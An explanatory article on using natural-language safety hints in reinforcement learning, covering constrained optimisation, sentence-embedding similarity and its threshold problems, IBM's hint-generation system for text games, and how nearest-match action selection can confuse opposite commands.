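# Natural-language safety hints for reinforcement learning agents and action selection by semantic similarity

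## How an agent chooses actions and how similarity between texts is measured

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. A safety hint is a short statement in ordinary language of what is safe or unsafe for the agent in its current situation, such as "turn off the stove". Hints appeal to designers because anyone can write one. But the agent computes with numbers, so a hint has no effect until some procedure connects it to the actions the agent can take. One common procedure turns the hint and the actions into vectors and treats closeness between vectors as relevance. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) attributes many failures of language-based agents to this connecting step rather than to weak optimisation. The paper adds that a more detailed sentence does not necessarily help, because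 the mapping from language to actions must be precise enough for the agent to execute.

### The learning loop in a household text game

ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of a home. *State2State* (2026) describes each episode as opening with a household scene and an instruction, such as to find, clean or heat an object. After each move, the agent reads a description of the result, and the game provides a set of admissible commands. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Commands are short strings such as "go to sink 1" or "clean apple 1" (*Cache-Efficient Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with LLM-Derived Priors*, 2025). Having a set of admissible commands makes learning easier. *TALES* (2025) notes that the space of everything one could type is intractable, and that earlier agents for text games relied on templates to reduce it to a learnable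 size.

Suppose the task is to clear the kitchen table. The agent has picked up the last item, a towel, and stands beside a hot stove. Three actions are available: "put towel on stove", "open drawer" and "examine stove".

Bista (2026) introduces the field's basic vocabulary in *Reinforcement Learning*. Here, the situation in the kitchen is the state, the command is the action, and the game returns a reward and a new state after each action. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all later rewards, with distant rewards counting for less because of a discount factor γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step is worth about 0.39 now. The agent is never told which command was correct and has only the rewards to go by, which in this game come at the very end. It also does not see the whole state, since a drawer may hide its contents, so *EnvRL* (2026)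 lets the choice of action depend on the full history of observations and commands.

The rule by which the agent chooses is its policy, usually a neural network. The network gives each available action a score $l_i$, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

If "put towel on stove" has a score of 2, "open drawer" 1 and "examine stove" 0, the agent picks them with probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Training raises the scores of actions that led to a higher return than expected and lowers the others. Putting the towel on the stove is the quickest way to clear the table, so an agent that learns from this reward alone will come to prefer it.

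### Putting a limit on cost

An obvious remedy is to subtract reward when something catches fire. Bista warns against relying on it: with a penalty of 100 for a collision, an agent may still collide if it expects to earn more elsewhere, or if the designer has scaled the penalty badly. Research on safe reinforcement learning therefore usually records violations in a separate number, the cost. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a decision problem with both quantities. In the form that Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, use, the agent must solve

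$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big] \le H$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $C_t$ is the cost (1 if the agent violates the rule at that step, otherwise 0), $H$ is the budget, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over many episodes under policy π. The budget limits only the average, so individual episodes can exceed it. Ignoring discounting, a budget of 2 permits two violations in every episode, but it also permits a hundred violations in each of two episodes out of 100 if the other 98 have none.

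A Lagrange multiplier, written λ, turns the constrained problem into one that ordinary algorithms can handle. The agent trains on reward minus λ times cost, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) spells out, while a second update adjusts λ:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - H)\big)$$

$J_C$ is the expected total cost under the current policy and η is a small step size. With H = 2, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, a cost of 5 per episode raises λ to 0.8, so violations are penalized more heavily. If the cost then drops to 1, λ falls to 0.7. Bista calls the multiplier a "learned price of constraint violation" and gives the example of a drone that serves mobile-phone users. Flying to a crowded spot at high power brings 5.2 more reward than the drone's average action but also 1.4 more cost. At λ = 4 this is a net gain of −0.4, so hovering is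 better, with 2.8 more reward, 0.2 more cost and a net gain of 2.0.

According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, this procedure converges to the best policy within the budget in the limit of infinite data. Before converging, it can violate the budget freely, because λ responds to cost the agent has already incurred. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to overshoot and oscillation in the multiplier, which they damped with terms from control engineering. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, still found oscillations and frequent violations in the older methods, including the damped version, and cut violations by up to 74% with a newer controller.

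All of this assumes that someone has supplied the cost function. If the rule is given only as a sentence, the system has to derive the cost from that sentence. One way is to measure how close the sentence is in meaning to what the agent is doing.

### From sentences to vectors

A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a text of any length into a vector of fixed length, called the text's embedding. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, set the pattern that many later encoders follow. They started from BERT, a language model that produces one vector for each piece of a word, and averaged those vectors. Similarity scores from the averages alone had a mean rank correlation of 0.55 with human ratings over seven test sets, below the 0.61 of an older method based on single-word vectors. So they trained the network further on about a million sentence pairs, each labelled by whether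 one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They used two copies of the network with identical weights, one for each sentence, and adjusted the weights so that the label could be predicted from the two vectors. This raised the correlation to 0.75.

Embedding each sentence separately also saves time. BERT by itself must read two sentences together to compare them, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours. With separate embeddings, it took about five seconds. An agent that checks its commands at every step depends on this speed, and separate embeddings let the system embed the hints just once, before the game begins.

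The usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for vectors in opposite directions to 1 for vectors in the same direction, and ignores their length. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses two. The hint "cloth on a hot stove can catch fire" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and the action "put towel on stove" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). All vectors in the example have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of their matching components, which here is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

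| Command | Embedding | Cosine with hint | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| put towel on stove | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | flagged | flagged |
| examine stove | (1, 0) | 0.80 | flagged | not flagged |
| open drawer | (0, 1) | 0.60 | not flagged | not flagged |

The threshold is the similarity above which the system counts a hint and a command as matching. With a threshold of 0.7, the system flags both commands that mention the stove, including the harmless one. At 0.9 it flags only the dangerous one, and at 0.97 it would flag nothing. The designer decides what a match means. Lou and colleagues treat high similarity between a rule and the agent's situation as a sign that the agent has broken the rule, whereas other systems treat a match as advice to follow.

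A similarity threshold chosen for one encoder cannot safely be reused with another. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six common encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. People gave 24.5% of the pairs a rating of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. With one encoder, 17.5% of the pairs met a cosine threshold of 0.8, while with another, 84.5% did. Yet the six encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. The order of the scores is therefore far more reliable than their absolute size, which is a problem for any safety check that uses a fixed cut-off.

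Replacing the cosine with another formula would not fix this. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) compared nineteen similarity measures on nineteen encoders. For encoders that spread their vectors evenly, as most of those trained for similarity do, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation by a negligible 0.001. The gain reached 0.055 for encoders whose vectors vary mostly along a few directions, where even unrelated sentences can appear similar.

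### Misses and false alarms

A matching step can go wrong in two ways. A miss is an unsafe command that it fails to flag, and a false alarm is a safe command that it flags. Suppose a system checks 100 commands, of which 10 are unsafe:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| Safe | 4 (false alarms) | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged commands that are unsafe, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of unsafe commands that the system flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure when unsafe commands are rare, because a system that never flagged anything would still get 90 of 100 right, compared with 94 for this one.

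Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall never falls, but precision usually does. In the kitchen example, a threshold of 0.7 gives full recall and a precision of one half, because "examine stove" is a false alarm. Precision also depends on the encoder. Tacheny counted a pair of texts as similar if people had rated it at least 0.8. At a cosine threshold of 0.8, precision ranged from 29.0% to 73.4% across six encoders. Fitting a rising curve for each encoder to convert its cosines into human ratings raised precision to between 78.9% and 85.9%. However, the fitted curves held only for ratings of the same kind. A safety system would presumably need judgements about which commands fall under which hints, and general ratings of sentence similarity are a doubtful substitute.

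### Where a sentence can enter the agent

Designers can use a hint to mask actions, change action scores, or add a cost during training, or they can give it to the policy as an extra input. Masks and score changes take effect before the command reaches the game, while a cost applies only after the agent has made the mistake. An extra input is available before the agent chooses, but it doesn't help until the policy has learned through training how to use it.

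An action mask is a list of forbidden actions. In the procedure described in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025), the system sets the score of each forbidden action to minus infinity and recalculates the probabilities over the rest. With "put towel on stove" masked, "open drawer" rises from 24% to 73% and "examine stove" from 9% to 27%. Huang and Ontañón proved in 2020 that masking at this point introduces no bias into the updates, as *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) recounts. However, *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) shows that no learning signal flows through a masked action, so training does not directly lower its raw score. Without the mask, the agent may still put the towel on the stove. A shield,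 which blocks actions that a formal model of the environment shows to be unsafe, acts at the same point as a mask.

Lowering a command's score makes the agent less likely to choose it but doesn't block it. If the system subtracts 2 from the score of "put towel on stove", the command's probability drops from 67% to 21%. A false alarm then does less harm, because the agent keeps a command it may need to finish the task, but the agent may also choose a dangerous command that was correctly matched.

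An agent can also compute action scores directly from vectors. In *The Natural Language of Actions*, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2019) estimated an action's value as the product of an action vector and a state vector, so that similar actions receive similar values. They learned the action vectors from which actions tend to occur near one another in demonstrations, so similarity reflects how people use the actions. A sentence encoder, by contrast, compares only the wording of commands, and similarly worded commands may have very different outcomes.

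With a cost, the matching step becomes part of the training signal. Each match adds 1 to the cost, and the Lagrange multiplier makes the matched behaviour less attractive over many episodes. The agent has to put the towel on the stove, probably many times, before it learns to avoid doing so, which is tolerable in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. The advantage is that what it learns persists. Tayal and colleagues make persistence the main distinction in their survey. Language that acts while the agent is running leaves the network unchanged, whereas language that acts through training changes all later behaviour. Errors persist too. If the matching step regularly misses violations of a rule, they add nothing to the cost, and the policy has no incentive to follow the rule.

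*The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a policy that takes a sentence as extra input a language-conditioned policy. Zhang, Koziak and Guo (2026) built one for ordinary task instructions in *Select-to-Act*. Their system embeds each instruction separately, scores it against the current state, and gives the selected one to the policy for the next several steps. It outperformed earlier agents that read all the instructions at once, which suggests that selecting the right instruction for the current state is useful. An untrained policy doesn't know what an embedding means, and can learn this only from reward or cost. Lou and colleagues therefore use a rule's embedding both to compute the cost and as an input to the policy, so that a single policy can learn to behave differently under different rules.

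## IBM's safety hints for agents in text games

IBM researchers designed a system that uses a safety hint both to compute a cost and to guide the agent's choice of command. It works in text games like the kitchen example, where the surroundings and available actions are already described in words. The system looks up objects in a graph of safety knowledge, writes a short hint such as "extinguish stove", and finds the commands closest to the hint in meaning. Much of the system builds on two earlier IBM projects, one on common sense and one on physical hazards.

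### Common sense from a knowledge graph

*Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* (Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues, 2020) introduced TextWorld Commonsense, a set of games in which the agent tidies a house by putting each object where it belongs. An agent without background knowledge has to discover by trial and error that an apple goes in the refrigerator. The researchers let their agents look this up in ConceptNet, a public knowledge graph that stores everyday facts as labelled edges between nodes. For example, an edge labelled "at location" leads from "apple" to "refrigerator".

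At each step, the agent picks out the noun phrases in the game's description, matches them to ConceptNet entries by their longest shared string of characters, and adds the new entries to those it has already met. The researchers tried three ways of collecting facts about these entries. The first fetched every direct link between them. The second kept only the links between objects and containers, assuming the others would be noise in a task about putting objects away. The third also brought in neighbouring concepts that the game had not mentioned. A neural network turns the collected facts into vectors and combines them with a vector summarising the game so far. The agent uses the result to choose a command.

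Agents with this knowledge performed better and more efficiently than agents without it, but they still did much worse than the 16 people who played the same games by picking commands from a drop-down list. The policy received the facts only as an extra input, so the agents had to learn from reward how to use them.

For the games, Murugesan and colleagues compiled 190 household objects and their proper places from vocabulary pages for learners of English. They avoided ConceptNet so that agents would not be given the answers. Ten annotators then judged whether placements made sense. They accepted the placements that the games treat as correct in 669 of 700 judgements (96%) and rejected other placements in 253 of 300 (84%).

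The researchers made the wrong placements tempting by choosing locations whose embeddings had a high cosine similarity to the embedding of the correct location. The annotators' rejections therefore show that a location with a similar embedding can easily be wrong, but not how often this happens, because the researchers had already removed the listed correct locations. In the other 47 of the 300 judgements, an annotator accepted a placement that the games treat as wrong, which suggests that the list of correct locations may be incomplete. Overlooking a second sensible place for a plate does no harm, but a similar gap in a graph of safety knowledge would mean a hazard that never triggers a hint.

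### Physical hazards in SCERL

TextWorld Commonsense, in which agents tidy a house, did not define safety violations. In 2022, *SCERL* (Safety-Constrained Environments for Reinforcement Learning) added them. Hoang, Ratnakar, Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues presented it at a workshop on language and reinforcement learning. They wrote it to join safe reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning in text games, two fields that had developed separately.

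The benchmark has a sample set of 20 games built on new logical rules for physical safety. One such rule might state that a cloth placed on a lit stove catches fire. The software tracks violations separately from the game's ordinary score, much as a CMDP keeps cost separate from reward. A generator can produce more games with different types of hazard and levels of difficulty.

On the project's software page, Hoang and colleagues list three safety problems that the games represent. Negative side effects are damage the agent does while pursuing an unrelated goal, such as scorching the worktop while cooking. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an agent when people can check only a small part of what it does. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without making irreversible errors. Safety hints are most directly relevant to safe exploration, because a warning about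 fire could teach the agent to avoid it before it causes one.

The *SCERL* abstract mentions "selected baseline results" but gives no figures. The patent examiner who later reviewed IBM's hint system described the benchmark's agents as knowledge-aware and commonsense agents, so the researchers appear to have applied the approach of TextWorld Commonsense to safety.

SCERL also reliably records when a violation occurs, which a real kitchen does not. Researchers can compare that record with the hints and count the misses and false alarms. For a method that relies on semantic closeness, these two counts would be more informative than the agent's final score, because an agent may score well in easy games even if the hints are poor.

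### How the system writes a hint

IBM filed a patent application for its hint system on 27 July 2023. Prosecution Insights' *Textually Guided Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a web page that tracks the application, reproduces the examiner's review of its 20 claims, which describe the method in some detail. The US patent office issued a non-final rejection of all 20 claims in March 2026, saying they describe an abstract idea and would have been obvious from earlier work.

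The kitchen example below is illustrative, with invented numbers. The agent must clear the table, and the game prints: "The stove is lit. A towel lies on the table. The drawer is closed."

The system starts from a safety concept net, a graph of general safety knowledge about things and how they are expected to interact. For the kitchen, it might contain the nodes "stove", "burning", "towel" and "fire". One edge records that a stove can be burning, and others record that a burning stove can ignite a towel and cause a fire. The graph isn't specific to this kitchen, so it can be used in many games.

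Next, the system uses the graph to pick out the entities of interest in the current state. It keeps the stove and the towel, which appear in the graph, and ignores the drawer, which does not. This saves work, but it also prevents the system from warning about any object the graph's builders left out.

The system then checks whether the attribute in each fact about these entities is semantically close to any node or edge in the graph. For example, the game describes the stove as "lit". The graph has no "lit" node, but the word has a similarity of 0.82 with the node "burning", above the threshold of 0.7, so the system treats the stove as a hazard. String matching, as in TextWorld Commonsense, would have missed this connection.

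Once the system has found a danger, it uses an antonym to produce advice. The opposite of "burning" is "extinguished", which the system reduces to its lemma, or dictionary form, "extinguish". It then adds the object's name to form the hint "extinguish stove". The examiner found no antonym step in SCERL or TextWorld Commonsense and cited a separate patent application on word analysis as precedent for it.

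The claims differ in which word the system reverses. In one, it finds the antonym of the matching node or edge in the graph, as in the example, while in another it finds the antonym of the attribute in the game's description. The opposite of "lit" is "unlit", which is already a base form, so the second method would give "unlit stove", which is not an instruction. That may still be close enough to the right command for the next step to work, but the hint then depends on the adjective the game's writer chose.

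Replacing a word with its antonym works best when the hazard is a condition the agent can reverse. An open gas tap and a wet floor give the sensible hints "close gas tap" and "dry floor". But a sharp knife left within a child's reach gives "blunt knife", when the agent should put the knife away, and a bottle of bleach has no obvious opposite. The graph would need to store remedies as well as dangers to handle such cases, and the system would then have little use for antonyms.

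### From the hint to a list of actions and a cost

The system then compares the hint with every action available in the current state and adds those with similar meanings to a safety hint action list. The table below continues the example with four available commands and two possible thresholds.

| Command | Similarity to "extinguish stove" | On the list at 0.70 | On the list at 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
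| turn off stove | 0.81 | yes | yes |
| turn up stove | 0.74 | yes | no |
| put towel on stove | 0.58 | no | no |
| open drawer | 0.15 | no | no |

With the lower threshold, the list of recommended actions includes turning the stove up as well as turning it off. The numbers are invented, but this could happen in practice because encoders often place phrases with opposite meanings close together. The system is especially vulnerable because its antonym step reverses a phrase's meaning, and the comparison that follows may not distinguish the new phrase from the original.

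From the hints, the system computes what the claims call a dynamic constraint cost on the agent's actions. The cost is dynamic because it depends on the current state. Opening the drawer may cost something while the stove is lit and nothing once it is off. None of the claims fixes a formula. A simple possibility is to charge the agent whenever there is a hint and it does something that is not on the list:

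$$C_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L_t \text{ is not empty and } a_t \notin L_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $L_t$ is the list at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the command the agent chooses. At a threshold of 0.78, only "turn off stove" carries no penalty. Putting the towel on the stove incurs a penalty, as it should, but opening the drawer incurs the same penalty. At 0.70, turning the stove up also carries no penalty.

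Making the cost depend on the degree of similarity would be worse. If the cost is 1 minus the cosine, putting the towel on the stove has a cost of 0.42 and opening the drawer has a cost of 0.85. The harmless command gets about twice the cost of the dangerous one because the towel command mentions the stove and the drawer command does not. Similarity to a recommended action can help to find that action, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the others are. To set a sensible cost, a designer would have to identify the dangerous commands separately, for example by comparing each one with the hazards in the graph.

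The agent then uses the hints and the cost to decide what to do. One claim specifies that it does so by a line search "governed by the safety hints and constraint cost". The title of the application suggests what this means. Constrained policy optimization is an algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017 for problems with a cost budget. It calculates a change to the policy that should raise reward while keeping cost within budget. The calculation relies on approximations, so the algorithm then checks the proposed change and shrinks it if necessary. With halving at each try, the check takes the form

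$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{j} \Delta$$

where θ stands for the weights of the policy network and Δ for the proposed change. The algorithm tries $j = 0$, then 1, then 2, and stops at the first value that passes three tests: estimated reward does not fall, estimated cost stays within the budget, and the new policy remains close to the old one. Suppose the budget is 2 violations per episode and the full change would bring the estimated cost to 2.6. Half the change gives 2.2, which is still too much. A quarter gives 1.9, and if the other two tests also come out well, the algorithm accepts it.

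A Lagrange multiplier reacts to violations the agent has already committed, whereas a line search rejects an update that looks likely to exceed the budget. The line search should therefore reduce violations during training. But its cost estimate comes from episodes played under the old policy and includes only what the cost function counts. If turning the stove up is on the list by mistake, an update that makes the agent do it more often passes the cost test.

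The examiner understood the line search differently. Against this claim, he cited a patent application by Mannor and others, which he described as a way to predict future states and actions so that the agent can choose a command based on where it leads. The claim's wording, which refers to determining "an action to take", fits his reading better than a change to the network's weights. Looking ahead can keep the agent from making a mistake on the current move, while a better policy update helps only in later episodes.

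After the agent acts, the system uses the result to update both the agent and the textual model of the environment. If the agent has turned off the stove, the text now describes the stove as off, which no longer matches "burning". The hint disappears, leaving the list empty, and the agent can clear the table without a penalty.

### The evidence that hints help

In a paper on the method, IBM researchers reported that agents with safety hints did better on safety-based games than agents without them. The abstract doesn't give the size of the improvement, and "better" could mean higher scores, fewer violations or both. The abstract also doesn't state how many games the agents played or whether any contained objects absent from training.

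The result is hard to interpret because a hint can help for reasons unrelated to safety knowledge. If a game awards points for turning off the stove, a list containing "turn off stove" gives the agent part of the solution. Any agent should do better with a shorter list of promising commands. Giving a third group of agents lists of the same length, filled with random commands, would show how much of the improvement comes from the content of the hints. Testing the hints without the cost, and the cost without the hints, would also help.

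Unfamiliar objects would be a harder test. Murugesan and colleagues trained their agents on games with two thirds of the objects and kept the remaining third for separate test games. The same split would suit safety hints well, because an agent that has met a lit stove many times in training can learn from the penalty alone to turn it off. A hint is most valuable when the agent first meets an object, such as a gas lamp, and the agent then depends entirely on the graph and the similarity scores being right.

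Errors can also accumulate. The system must pick the right entity, match its attribute to the right node, find a suitable antonym and select the right command. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed only 66% of the time. The real rates may be much higher in a small game with a limited vocabulary. But a comparison of final scores does not reveal these rates, so it does not show which step most needs improvement.

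### What people still have to supply

Once running, the system generates hints without human help, but the knowledge behind them comes from people, mostly through the graph. Someone has to decide that a burning stove and a towel are a dangerous combination. A general source such as ConceptNet can supply many ordinary facts about stoves and towels, but facts about where things belong don't identify what can go wrong. For a related set of games covering five safety problems, IBM researchers annotated the constraints and goals from real-life examples of safety.

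The antonym step needs a source of opposites. People also compiled the antonym dictionaries that can supply them, and produced the sentence ratings and labels used to train many encoders. These resources are general, so a designer can reuse them without writing anything new for kitchens. But nobody compiled them with safety in mind, and a word's dictionary antonym is not necessarily the remedy for a hazard.

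The designer also has to set two thresholds, one for matching attributes to the graph and one for matching hints to commands. Tacheny's comparison of encoders suggests that both would need resetting whenever the encoder changes. If the first threshold is too high, the system never detects that the stove is lit. If the second is too high, the system detects the lit stove but finds no command to recommend. When the list of recommended commands is empty, the simple cost formula above assigns zero cost to every command, including putting the towel on the stove.

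The system finds the entities, compares the vectors and computes the cost without further human judgement, which is the design's main attraction over writing a hint for every situation. A person states once that burning things ignite cloth, and the system can apply this to a stove, a candle or a fireplace, provided that the graph covers them and the similarity scores are high enough. Whether this saves work overall depends on how much checking the graph needs. Checking a sample of about 300 placements in TextWorld Commonsense took 1,000 judgements, and hazards involve combinations of objects, which are far more numerous.

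### Editing the rules directly

Safety rules can also change after training. For example, a household may buy a cat, or a factory may forbid a tool during maintenance. In IBM's system, someone could add the new hazard to the graph, and the agent would receive new hints the next time it encountered that hazard. But a policy trained on the old costs would not reliably avoid the hazard until it had trained on the new costs, except where the hints directly steer its choice of command.

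In *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications* (2026), Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth propose that people should normally change an agent's behavior by editing a graph. The graph contains applicability rules, hard constraints and soft preferences. Applicability rules describe when an action makes sense, for example that only items marked dishwasher-safe go in the dishwasher. Hard constraints forbid actions outright. Soft preferences, such as avoiding noisy actions at night, express trade-offs that the agent may override when necessary.

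For hard constraints, the system evaluates a function $C(s,a,G)$, which is 1 if the graph forbids action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 if it does not. It then restricts the policy to the actions that remain:

$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid s, G) \propto \pi(a \mid s, G)\cdot \mathbf{1}[C(s,a,G)=0]$$

The last factor is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, so it is an action mask that the system recomputes from the graph at every step. Adding a rule against putting cloth on a lit stove prevents the agent from choosing "put towel on stove" from the next move on, without retraining the network. If the rules forbid every available action, the formula gives no valid probabilities, so the designer has to provide a default such as stopping.

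The constraint prevents the agent from putting the towel on the stove, whatever the policy has learned. But it doesn't require the agent to turn the stove off, so an agent that opens the drawer and walks away doesn't violate it. IBM's hint specifies this action, though the agent may ignore the hint.

Preferences work through the reward. The system subtracts a penalty $c_P$ from the ordinary reward $r$:

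$$r_G(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, c_P(s,a,G)$$

Here λ sets the weight of the preferences and, unlike a Lagrange multiplier, is not tied to a cost budget. If vacuuming earns a reward of 1 and has a noise penalty of 2 at night, a weight of 0.3 leaves a net reward of 0.4. Editing the preference changes this reward at once, but a trained policy does not respond to the change until it is retrained. Khandelwal and colleagues accept that limited retraining may be necessary. Alternatively, the system can use preferences to reweight the permitted actions when the agent chooses among them, which takes effect immediately.

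They also separate edits that use the graph's existing vocabulary from edits that extend it. Forbidding metal in a microwave the agent already knows is an edit of the first, simpler kind. Adding a new appliance with features the agent has never observed may require some training, even in their scheme.

They argue against relying on sentences alone because natural language is "easy to author but unstable for compliance". A sentence can be ambiguous, and a large collection of sentences is hard to check for contradictions. To block an action, the system needs a condition a machine can test. They would let people write changes as sentences and then translate those sentences into the graph, so that the agent consults only the graph when it acts.

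Even after that translation, the system must match words to the world. A rule about lit stoves works only if the system can recognise a lit stove, and the game may print "a flame flickers on the hob". An exact search for "lit" and "stove" would miss this, so the constraint would have no effect. IBM's closeness test could make the connection, but it might also wrongly flag a tea towel with a flame pattern. Khandelwal and colleagues call this grounding failure "a central risk" and treat reliable grounding as a prerequisite for the guarantees they claim. Their paper is a proposal without experiments. They suggest testing the idea by measuring how well an agent performs immediately after an edit, whether it obeys the new constraints, and how quickly a fixed amount of retraining restores its performance.

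## Picking the closest available action, and the trouble with negation and opposites

IBM's system recommends the available commands closest in meaning to a hint, but its reported results do not show how often that step picks the right command. The best-documented test of nearest-match selection comes from research on planning. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) had language models plan household chores in ordinary English, then replaced each step with the most similar action that a simulator accepts. The simulator could then run far more of the plans, but people judged fewer of the plans correct. A more serious problem for safety hints is that a sentence and its opposite often have very similar embeddings, as tests of sentence encoders show.

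### From free-form steps to permitted actions

The simulator, VirtualHome, accepts 47,522 different steps, which combine 42 basic actions with the objects they apply to. Language models often write steps it doesn't accept, such as "open TV" instead of "switch on TV", or "microwave the chocolate milk", when the simulator supports neither the action nor the object.

To choose each step, the language model first writes several candidate phrases. The system scores every permitted action $a$ against every phrase $p$ and picks the action with the highest score:

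$$\text{score}(a,p) = \cos\big(f(p), f(a)\big) + \beta\, P(p)$$

Here $f$ is a sentence encoder, $P(p)$ is the average log-probability that the language model assigns to the pieces of words in the phrase, and β is the weight on that average. The numbers in this example are invented, with β = 0.3. The phrase "shut off the burner" has an average log-probability of −0.5 and a cosine of 0.82 with "turn off stove", for a score of 0.67. A less likely phrase, "go out of the kitchen", has an average log-probability of −0.9 and a cosine of 0.90 with "leave kitchen", for a score of 0.63. The system therefore turns off the stove. But if "shut off the burner" also has a cosine of 0.80 with "turn on stove", that action scores 0.65, and a small error in the encoder would be enough to make the system turn on the stove instead.

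The system adds the chosen action to the prompt before the model writes the next phrase, so later steps follow from actions the simulator accepts. The prompt also includes a worked example, the one whose task name is most similar to the new task. If the best action's score falls below a cut-off, the plan ends.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 88 tasks in seven simulated homes. Ten people judged whether each plan would complete its task.

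| Plans | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, original wording | 7.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3, full method | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Codex, original wording | 18.1% | 64.9% |
| Codex, full method | 78.6% | 54.9% |
| Written by people | 100% | 70.1% |

A plan is executable if the simulator can parse every step and each step meets its preconditions, such as the fridge being open before the agent takes out the milk. Nearest-match selection ensures only that the simulator can parse the steps, so executability stays well below 100%. The standard errors for correctness are between 5 and 8 percentage points, so the drops of 12 and 10 points are rough estimates.

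Of the method's three parts, the matching step contributed most to executability. Without it, executability fell to 36% for GPT-3 and 31% for Codex. The choice of sentence encoder made little difference, but averaging single-word vectors instead reduced executability to about 47%. The researchers did not repeat the human ratings for the partial versions, so it is unclear how much of the lost correctness came from matching. They found two main sources of error in the plans. The encoder was poor at matching compound steps such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" to a single short action. Plans also stopped too early, partly because the simulator lacked some necessary actions and no available action was similar enough.

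Swapped opposites are not among these main errors. One likely reason is that a list of 47,522 actions often contains a nearly identical counterpart to a phrase, and "switch off light" matches itself better than it matches "switch on light". A safety hint may have no close counterpart, because its writer may not know the game's wording and the game may offer only a handful of commands. The nearest command may then be the hint's opposite. A cut-off does not help in that case, because it rejects only matches with low scores.

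### Learning which commands suit a situation

An agent can also learn from reward which commands suit a situation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2015) used one network to turn the state description into a vector and another to do the same for each available action. The inner product of the two vectors estimates the return from taking that action. Training adjusts both networks until actions that lead to good endings have high values, so "relevance" here means usefulness rather than similar wording.

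The method earned an average reward of 18.7 in one story game and 11.2 in another, against 9.0 and 5.2 for the best of the simpler networks. In both games, the player picks from a short list of described actions. In one scene, people on the street look up in terror and flee. The trained network assigned a value of 16.6 to "Look up" and −21.5 to ignoring the alarm.

To check whether the agent had merely memorised strings, He and colleagues had two people reword nearly all the actions in the harder game. Without further training, the agent's average reward fell only from 11.2 to 10.5. They concluded that the network extracts meaning from the text.

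In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) tested a later version of the same design and reached a less favourable conclusion. They replaced every description and command with a fixed random vector, so even texts that differed by one word had unrelated vectors. Across 12 text adventures, the agent with random vectors finished with an average of 25% of the available points, compared with 21% for the agent that read the words, and did worse in only one game.

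The two results are compatible. To an agent trained with random vectors, a reworded command is completely new, so the agent should fail the rewording test that He and colleagues' agent passed. But Yao and colleagues' agents were trained and scored in the same game, which gave them a short list of valid commands at each step. An agent can then memorise which command earned reward in which place. This is another reason to test safety hints on unfamiliar objects and new wording.

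Yao and colleagues also suggest that giving similar texts very different vectors may help, because a few words can greatly change an action's value. A network trained on reward can learn to distinguish turning a stove on from turning it off, but only after training on the consequences of both. A ready-made sentence encoder doesn't need this training, but it must distinguish the two actions by their wording alone.

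### How opposites and negations score

*Text-based Adventures of the Golovin AI Agent* (2017) gives a small example of this problem. The agent was in a closet with a gun on the floor. It ranked "get gun" first with a score of 0.174, followed by "drop gun" with 0.113 and "take gun" with 0.089. The agent chose correctly, but it ranked the opposite of the best command above a synonym. If "get gun" had been unavailable, it would have tried "drop gun" even though it was not holding the gun.

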